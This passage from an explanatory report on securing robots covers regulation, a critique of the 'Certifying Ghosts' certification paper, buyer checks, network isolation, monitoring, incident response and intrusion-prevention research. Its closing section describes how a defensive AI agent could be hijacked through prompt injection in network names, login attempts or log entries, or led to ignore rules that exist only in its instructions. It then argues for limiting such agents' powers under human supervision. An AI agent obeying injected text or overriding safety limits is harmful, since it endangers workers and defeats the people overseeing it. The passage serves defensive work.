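The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. R15.06 is voluntary, though workplace regulators and courts can use it as a measure of good practice. Some states have their own rules. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features. Its law treats a unique password for each device, or a forced change before first use, as reasonable protection for logins from outside the local network. Hookii's shared login would not have qualified.

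Foreign-made robots may also face separate restrictions, for which drones are the clearest precedent. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment before it goes on sale, added foreign-made drones to a list that blocks approval of new models. Models already approved could stay on sale. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened a national security investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery. The investigation could lead to tariffs, which would raise robot prices without making robots more secure. Members of Congress have also proposed barring federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots. The FCC and the Commerce Department can act without a new law, so a foreign manufacturer should check their current decisions before each launch.

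Rules based on a robot's origin address the risk that a foreign government could misuse the manufacturer's access, but not ordinary flaws in robots made elsewhere. For example, the robot dog made by Ghost Robotics, an American company, also lacked authentication.

### Whether a certificate goes stale

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has undermined the Cyber Resilience Act before the Act's main duties begin. It uses cases like the following. Suppose a European manufacturer tests a robot mower in March 2028, finds no known exploitable flaws and adds the CE marking. In April, an AI agent finds an exploitable flaw for about $100. The mower hasn't changed and still carries the marking, but an attacker can now take it over.

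The argument is that the Act relies on four assumptions about the world. AI agents strain the first, which Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can survive, and destroy the other three, which would need new law. Comparing them with the Act's continuing duties gives a more mixed picture:

| Assumption | What the Act requires after launch | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | Handle flaws according to risk | Companies may get more reports than they can check |
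| A manufacturer can know the exploitable flaws at launch | Update the risk assessment and keep testing during the support period | The CE marking looks the same after someone finds a new flaw |
| Attacks are rare and noticeable | Report an attack when there is reliable evidence | A robot without good logs may hide one |
| Fixes keep up with attacks | Fix flaws without delay, and withdraw or recall a product if necessary | Some robots are offline or can't update quickly |

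Mayoral-Vilches is right that the formal assessment happens once and that a stronger attacker doesn't trigger a new one. Only a substantial modification of the product does. A buyer would be wrong to treat the marking as proof of current security.

But the paper goes too far in describing a "one-and-done certificate" and a law that cannot take account of attackers' growing abilities. According to Orrick, the July guidance requires manufacturers to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than mechanically repeat the same ones. If cheap AI agents can find flaws that last year's tests missed, a manufacturer would have trouble defending a decision to keep using those tests. The Act also requires a manufacturer to act immediately if it has reason to believe that its product no longer complies.

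The duty to report a vulnerability applies only when there is reliable evidence that it has been exploited. Automated tools may probe every exposed robot all day, but a probe is not a successful attack. This also weakens the claim that attacks will become impossible to distinguish from background noise. The greater danger is that a manufacturer never looks for evidence of exploitation, because a company that keeps no logs will rarely become "aware" of an exploited vulnerability.

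The fourth assumption has the best data behind it. In a collection of 3,549 flaws with known exploits, the median time between publication and the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches notes that the data cover only exploited flaws, which make up under 1% of recent flaws, and that most of the fall happened before AI agents could exploit flaws. The paper repeats the analysis with a European database, but 1,628 of its 1,632 records also appear in the US government's catalogue, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

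The figures also cover software in general. There are far fewer known attacks on robots, but robot owners often install fixes more slowly, so a short gap could do more damage once criminals start targeting robots.

Mayoral-Vilches would replace the one-time assessment with a certificate showing that an AI agent continuously tests and defends the product. Alias Robotics sells such an agent, and the paper's evidence on robots comes from the company's own experiment. Continuous testing would help when the agent finds a flaw before attackers do, but the certificate could also become outdated if the agent fell behind the attackers' tools. This approach would also add a powerful program to every robot, and Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the program itself could be attacked.

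A more modest rule would let manufacturers choose the tools. It could require them to test with current AI agents at every major firmware release, and at least once a year, and to publish the date of each test and the version tested. Buyers could then see how old the evidence is, which they can't tell from the CE marking. The existing duties might achieve the same result, but that depends largely on how strictly national authorities enforce them, and the authorities can't start enforcing the design rules until December 2027.

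## Buying, isolating and monitoring robots in use

An organisation that runs robots it did not design, such as the warehouse with 20 humanoids, can't repair their firmware and can learn little from a certificate about how secure they are today. But it controls which robots it buys, what they can connect to, and how staff respond when one behaves strangely.

### Questions before buying

A salesperson can answer "yes" to almost any security question, so a buyer should ask for evidence that someone else can check. CISA's *Priority Considerations for Operational Technology Owners and Operators When Purchasing Digital Products* (2025) lists questions for buyers of industrial control equipment. It condenses CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a guide with contributions from the NSA, the FBI and agencies in other countries. The table adapts some of those questions to robots and adds others:

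| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long will security updates continue? | An end date in the contract, covering the operating system and ROS 2 as well as the robot | The robot's software loses support before the robot does |
| Who handles reports of flaws? | A published policy, and a person's reply to a test email | The only address belongs to the sales team |
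| How has the manufacturer fixed past flaws? | Dated notices that name the affected and fixed versions | Researchers have published flaws, but the manufacturer has published no notices |
| Where does the robot send data? | A list of servers, countries and purposes that matches a recording of its traffic | Connections that are not on the list |
| What works without the cloud? | A full day's work with the internet cut off, including a restart | The robot won't start until it reaches a server |
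| Which radios does it have, and can the owner switch them off? | A parts list, and a radio scan after switching them off | A SIM card that nobody mentioned |
| What does it log? | A sample showing logins, restarts and changed settings | Only the manufacturer can read the logs |

Several flaws with prompt, well-documented fixes are better evidence than an empty page, which may only mean that nobody has looked.

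The buyer can check most of the answers by borrowing one robot for two weeks and recording its traffic on an isolated network. To look for a hidden mobile connection, the buyer can switch off the robot's Wi-Fi network and try to reach the robot through its app from a phone elsewhere. If the app still works, the robot has another route to the internet. If it doesn't, the robot could still have a modem that only sends data to the manufacturer. A trial can also miss video that the robot uploads only after a fault, so the owner should repeat the recording after major updates.

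CISA also suggests asking whether the warranty lets the owner add security software and whether the product keeps working normally during a security scan. A buyer should get both answers in the contract. A humanoid should be on a support frame for its first scan, because the scan could crash a program and make the robot fall.

The FCC has blocked imports of Chinese humanoid robots and robot dogs, according to *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* (Sweezy, 2026). US buyers should also ask whether the rule covers the exact model they are considering, and whether spare parts and replacements will remain available. The ban does not secure robots that are already in the building.

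### Network separation and its limits

The warehouse should put its robots on their own network, with a firewall that enforces four rules:

- Robots can't open connections to office computers.
- Only the control station can send commands to robots.
- Robots can reach only listed internet addresses, such as the update server.
- Robots can't connect to each other unless their work requires it.

Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, tested a stricter version on a Unitree Go2 Pro. They put a small computer between the robot and the ordinary Wi-Fi, so the robot connected only to a private network, and switched on ROS 2's optional protections in strict mode. An attacker on the ordinary Wi-Fi couldn't find the robot, connect to it, read its messages or make it move. Separation alone hid the robot, but ROS 2's protections blocked the false movement commands, so the setup needed both.

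The protections raised average processor use on the small computer from 31% to 40%, and peak use from 65% to 89%, which leaves little room for other work at the peak. The test excluded attackers who had valid credentials or could touch the robot, and it did not include Bluetooth.

| Attack | What a separate network does |
|---|---|
| A visitor on the office Wi-Fi looks for robots | Blocks it |
| A hijacked robot attacks office computers | Blocks it, unless a firewall rule allows that connection |
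| An intruder sends commands through the manufacturer's cloud | Doesn't help while the robot stays connected to that cloud |
| An intruder uses the robot's own mobile modem | Doesn't help |
| Someone nearby takes over the robot by Bluetooth | Doesn't stop the takeover, but limits what the attacker can reach next |
| An intruder takes over the control station | Doesn't help, because the robots obey that station |

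*Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes a test by Alias Robotics in which the company's own defensive product blocked direct attacks on the robots it protected, but the testers still hijacked two robots through their control stations. The control station therefore needs at least as much protection as the robots, and nobody should use it for email or web browsing.

**Mobile data.** The Hookii mower had a 4G modem, so blocking it on the home router would not have cut it off from the internet. The simplest solution is to buy a model without a modem. Otherwise, the owner can ask the manufacturer to disable the modem, or a company can ask a mobile operator for a SIM that routes traffic through the company's firewall. Removing the SIM may also disable theft tracking or remote support.

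The owner should switch Bluetooth off after setup and use a phone or scanner to check that the robot has stopped responding. Some robots don't offer that option, and distance gives limited protection because a radio like the HOBOT window cleaner's may be reachable from a car park. Staff can still keep idle robots fully switched off and update each new robot before bringing it near the others, so that a wormable attack has fewer chances to spread.

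**Remote access.** The manufacturer's support staff should be able to connect only when a named employee opens a session, and the session should close automatically. The owner should also remove former employees' accounts, and should test these settings after every update because Yarbo's updates restored an old default password. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts the connection, but Mejía and colleagues point out that it doesn't control which ROS 2 messages a user may send once connected.

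### What to monitor

The owner can monitor a robot's connections without decrypting its traffic, because the unencrypted headers show where the robot connects, when, and how much data it sends. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite researchers who worked out people's activity at home from the headers of robot vacuums' traffic. A G1 that normally reports every 300 seconds deserves attention if it contacts a new server or suddenly sends ten times as much data.

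The control station should log who sent each command and which job it belonged to, then copy the log to a computer that a hijacked robot can't reach.

The warehouse should also compare each robot's movement with its assigned work. Useful alarms include ones for moving without a job, entering a closed area and exceeding the site's speed limit. A hijacked robot may report a false position, so at least one check should use equipment outside the robot, such as a ceiling camera or a door sensor.

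Software that learns what normal traffic looks like could catch attacks that these rules miss, but it may raise too many false alarms. Sabouri reports that such detectors are 97% to 99% accurate on general robot and device traffic. Legged robots are harder to monitor because their messages change with every step and every new surface. A detector that checked each of 20 robots once a minute and wrongly raised an alarm in 1% of checks would give staff 96 false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

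Recordings of real attacks on legged robots are also scarce, so developers have little labelled data for training detectors. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cites a simulated study in which the best detector trained on labelled attacks reached 97% accuracy, while one trained without labels reached 64%. For now, a warehouse would probably do better with a few simple rules that its staff understand.

### When a robot may be hijacked

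Suppose one of the humanoids puts down its box and walks towards the packing tables without a job. Staff can't immediately tell whether it has a fault or an attacker is controlling it, but the first steps are the same:

1. **Protect people.** Move everyone out of the robot's reach, including anyone who wants to investigate. Keep them away from the other robots too, because an attack may have spread.
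2. **Stop motion.** Use the physical stop on the robot. The app may not work, and a flaw in Ghost Robotics' robot dog lets an attacker lock out the real operator. A humanoid may fall when it loses power, so people have to move away first.
3. **Isolate the robot.** Cut its network connection, suspend its cloud account, and move other robots out of Bluetooth range. This comes after stopping because a robot that loses its connection may carry on with its last command or walk to its charger.
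4. **Preserve evidence.** Save the firewall logs, control station logs and camera footage, then copy the robot's own logs before anyone resets it. The Hookii mower held more than 8.4 gigabytes of them. Cutting the power erases whatever was in working memory, but that loss is acceptable if the robot was endangering someone.
5. **Restore service.** Reinstall firmware from the manufacturer, change every password the robot stored, and close the route the attacker used. A factory reset may not be enough, since Yarbo's backdoor survived one. Test the robot in an empty, fenced area before it works near people again.

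Someone should call the manufacturer as soon as the robot is isolated, because other customers may be in danger and the manufacturer may have a legal deadline for reporting the attack. Each shift also needs a named person who can stop all 20 robots without asking a manager, because leaving a second hijacked robot running among staff could be much worse than an expensive one-hour stoppage over a faulty sensor.

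Staff should practise with a real robot, because finding the stop button takes longer than they expect. Simulation can help with planning. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool that shows how selected attacks would change a robot's behaviour. VicOne designed it for developers, and it needs a digital model of the robot, so a warehouse would probably have to ask its supplier to run the tests.

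### RIPS: automatic defence with fixed rules

Automated defence could respond before a person reaches the stop button. RIPS (Robotic Intrusion Prevention System) is research software that monitors a robot's ROS 2 messages and restricts the robot when something breaks a rule. *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2* (Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz, 2024) describes a test on a TIAGo, a wheeled, one-armed robot the researchers had programmed to welcome party guests.

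One part of RIPS regularly lists the programs on the robot and the topics they use, and reads selected messages. The other part compares this information with rules written by an administrator, such as "no more than four programs may receive the camera images". If a rule is broken, RIPS can sound an alarm or raise the alert level, which puts the robot into a more restricted mode. By default, only a person can lower the level.

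The team staged three attacks and ran each setting ten times:

| Attack | Automatic response | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised program receives camera images | Switches off the camera | The attacker got 0.8 seconds of video with checks every half second, or 0.2 seconds with checks every tenth of a second |
| A recording program orders the robot into a restricted area | Bars the robot from that area and switches off the camera | 0.83 seconds to respond |
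| A program sends a message containing attack code | Halts the robot | 0.15 to 0.33 seconds when RIPS read one topic, 1.9 to 3.8 seconds when it read nearly all of them |

At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the TIAGo could travel 1.25 metres in the 0.83 seconds before the restriction took effect, plus its braking distance. For the third attack, the paper gives a worst case of under 3 metres, but at top speed the robot would travel 5.7 metres in the average response time of 3.8 seconds. That average is doubtful, because ten positive times averaging 3.8 seconds can't have the published standard deviation of 23 seconds. The median was 1.1 seconds, so the typical response was much faster, but the paper doesn't establish how slow the slowest one was.

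Reading every message was also impractical. The receptionist software had 213 topics, and reading one, a stream of 3D camera data, slowed the whole system. An administrator therefore has to choose which topics to watch and could miss an attack on the others.

The results show that fixed rules can stop known attacks on a real robot. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the same team designed the attacks and wrote the rules. In the second test, for example, an attacker who took over a program with permission to navigate would not have broken the rule. The team also didn't report how often RIPS raises false alarms in normal use. 0.83 seconds may also be too slow for a legged robot. Sabouri notes that a trotting robot dog completes a full cycle of steps in about half a second, and that a defence must detect an attack within a fraction of that time to prevent a fall.

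Few owners could install RIPS on a robot they bought, because it requires ROS 2's protections in strict mode. The G1, for example, sent its internal messages unencrypted. The prototype also monitors only topics, so it detected the navigation order indirectly, through the feedback messages that go with it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers monitoring and enforcement for ROS 2 actions, which handle longer tasks such as driving to a position.

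### The Robot Immune System comparison

The Robot Immune System, Alias Robotics' defensive product, combines a firewall, tighter settings, logs for investigators, and an AI agent that looks for intrusions and responds to them. In the company's own test, it cut the attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a G1 and from 75% to 8% on a Hookii mower. *Certifying Ghosts* also reports that the attacker never gained root access to the G1 or overrode the mower's safety limits while the product was running.

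These are large reductions, but a buyer can't tell how far to trust them because the paper doesn't list the attacker's objectives or state the number of runs. It reports that the product flagged intrusions within 8 seconds on the G1 and 12 on the mower, but calls the timings in its response timeline "illustrative". It also wrongly attributes all 38 flaws to the mower, which had only 9. That error doesn't change the success rates, but it is another reason to want the underlying data.

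The comparison also can't separate the AI agent's effect from that of the firewall and tighter settings, which were added with it. Closing the mower's debugging service, for example, would have blocked the first step of the published attack without any AI. The response described for the G1's agent included replacing encryption keys shared by the whole fleet, which a single owner probably couldn't do without Unitree's help.

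### Giving a defensive agent control of a robot

The best argument for a defensive agent is that it can respond quickly, even at night, when an attacking agent can keep working and nobody is watching the alarms. But an agent that can stop a robot can also stop it at the wrong moment. In the Alias Robotics test, the mower halted safely, which is easy on a flat lawn. Stopping other robots could make a humanoid fall while carrying a heavy box, or lock an exoskeleton while its wearer is on the stairs.

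CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by agencies from seven countries, warns that false alarms from AI can cause downtime or safety incidents, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal reads the guidance as urging caution about letting language models make safety decisions, because the models are unpredictable and hard to explain.

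Defending a robot is also harder when it has to keep working. *Certifying Ghosts* cites 23 simulated contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of flaws and attacking agents broke in 28.3% of the time. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running and prevented every intrusion, the two sides' success rates no longer differed by a statistically significant amount.

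An attacker could also target the agent. It reads text that outsiders can write, such as network names, login attempts and log entries, any of which could contain a prompt injection. If the agent has root access, an attacker who controls it may gain the same access. Even without controlling it, an attacker could set off alarms to shut down the warehouse. *Certifying Ghosts* itself expects people to supervise such agents.

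These risks are a reason to limit the agent's powers according to the harm a wrong decision could do:

| Action | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Alert staff and save logs | The agent |
| Block a network connection | The agent, if tests show that the robot stays safe without it |
| Request a stop | The agent, if a separate safety controller chooses how to stop |
| Change keys, install firmware or restart the robot | A person, after the robot has stopped |
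| Start a movement or loosen a safety limit | A person at the robot, never the agent |

The safety controller itself should enforce the last row, because an attacker could get the agent to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. Before buying such a product, the warehouse should ask for two results that *Certifying Ghosts* doesn't give: the attacker's success rate with the firewall on and the AI agent off, and the number of times the agent wrongly stopped a robot during a month of normal work.
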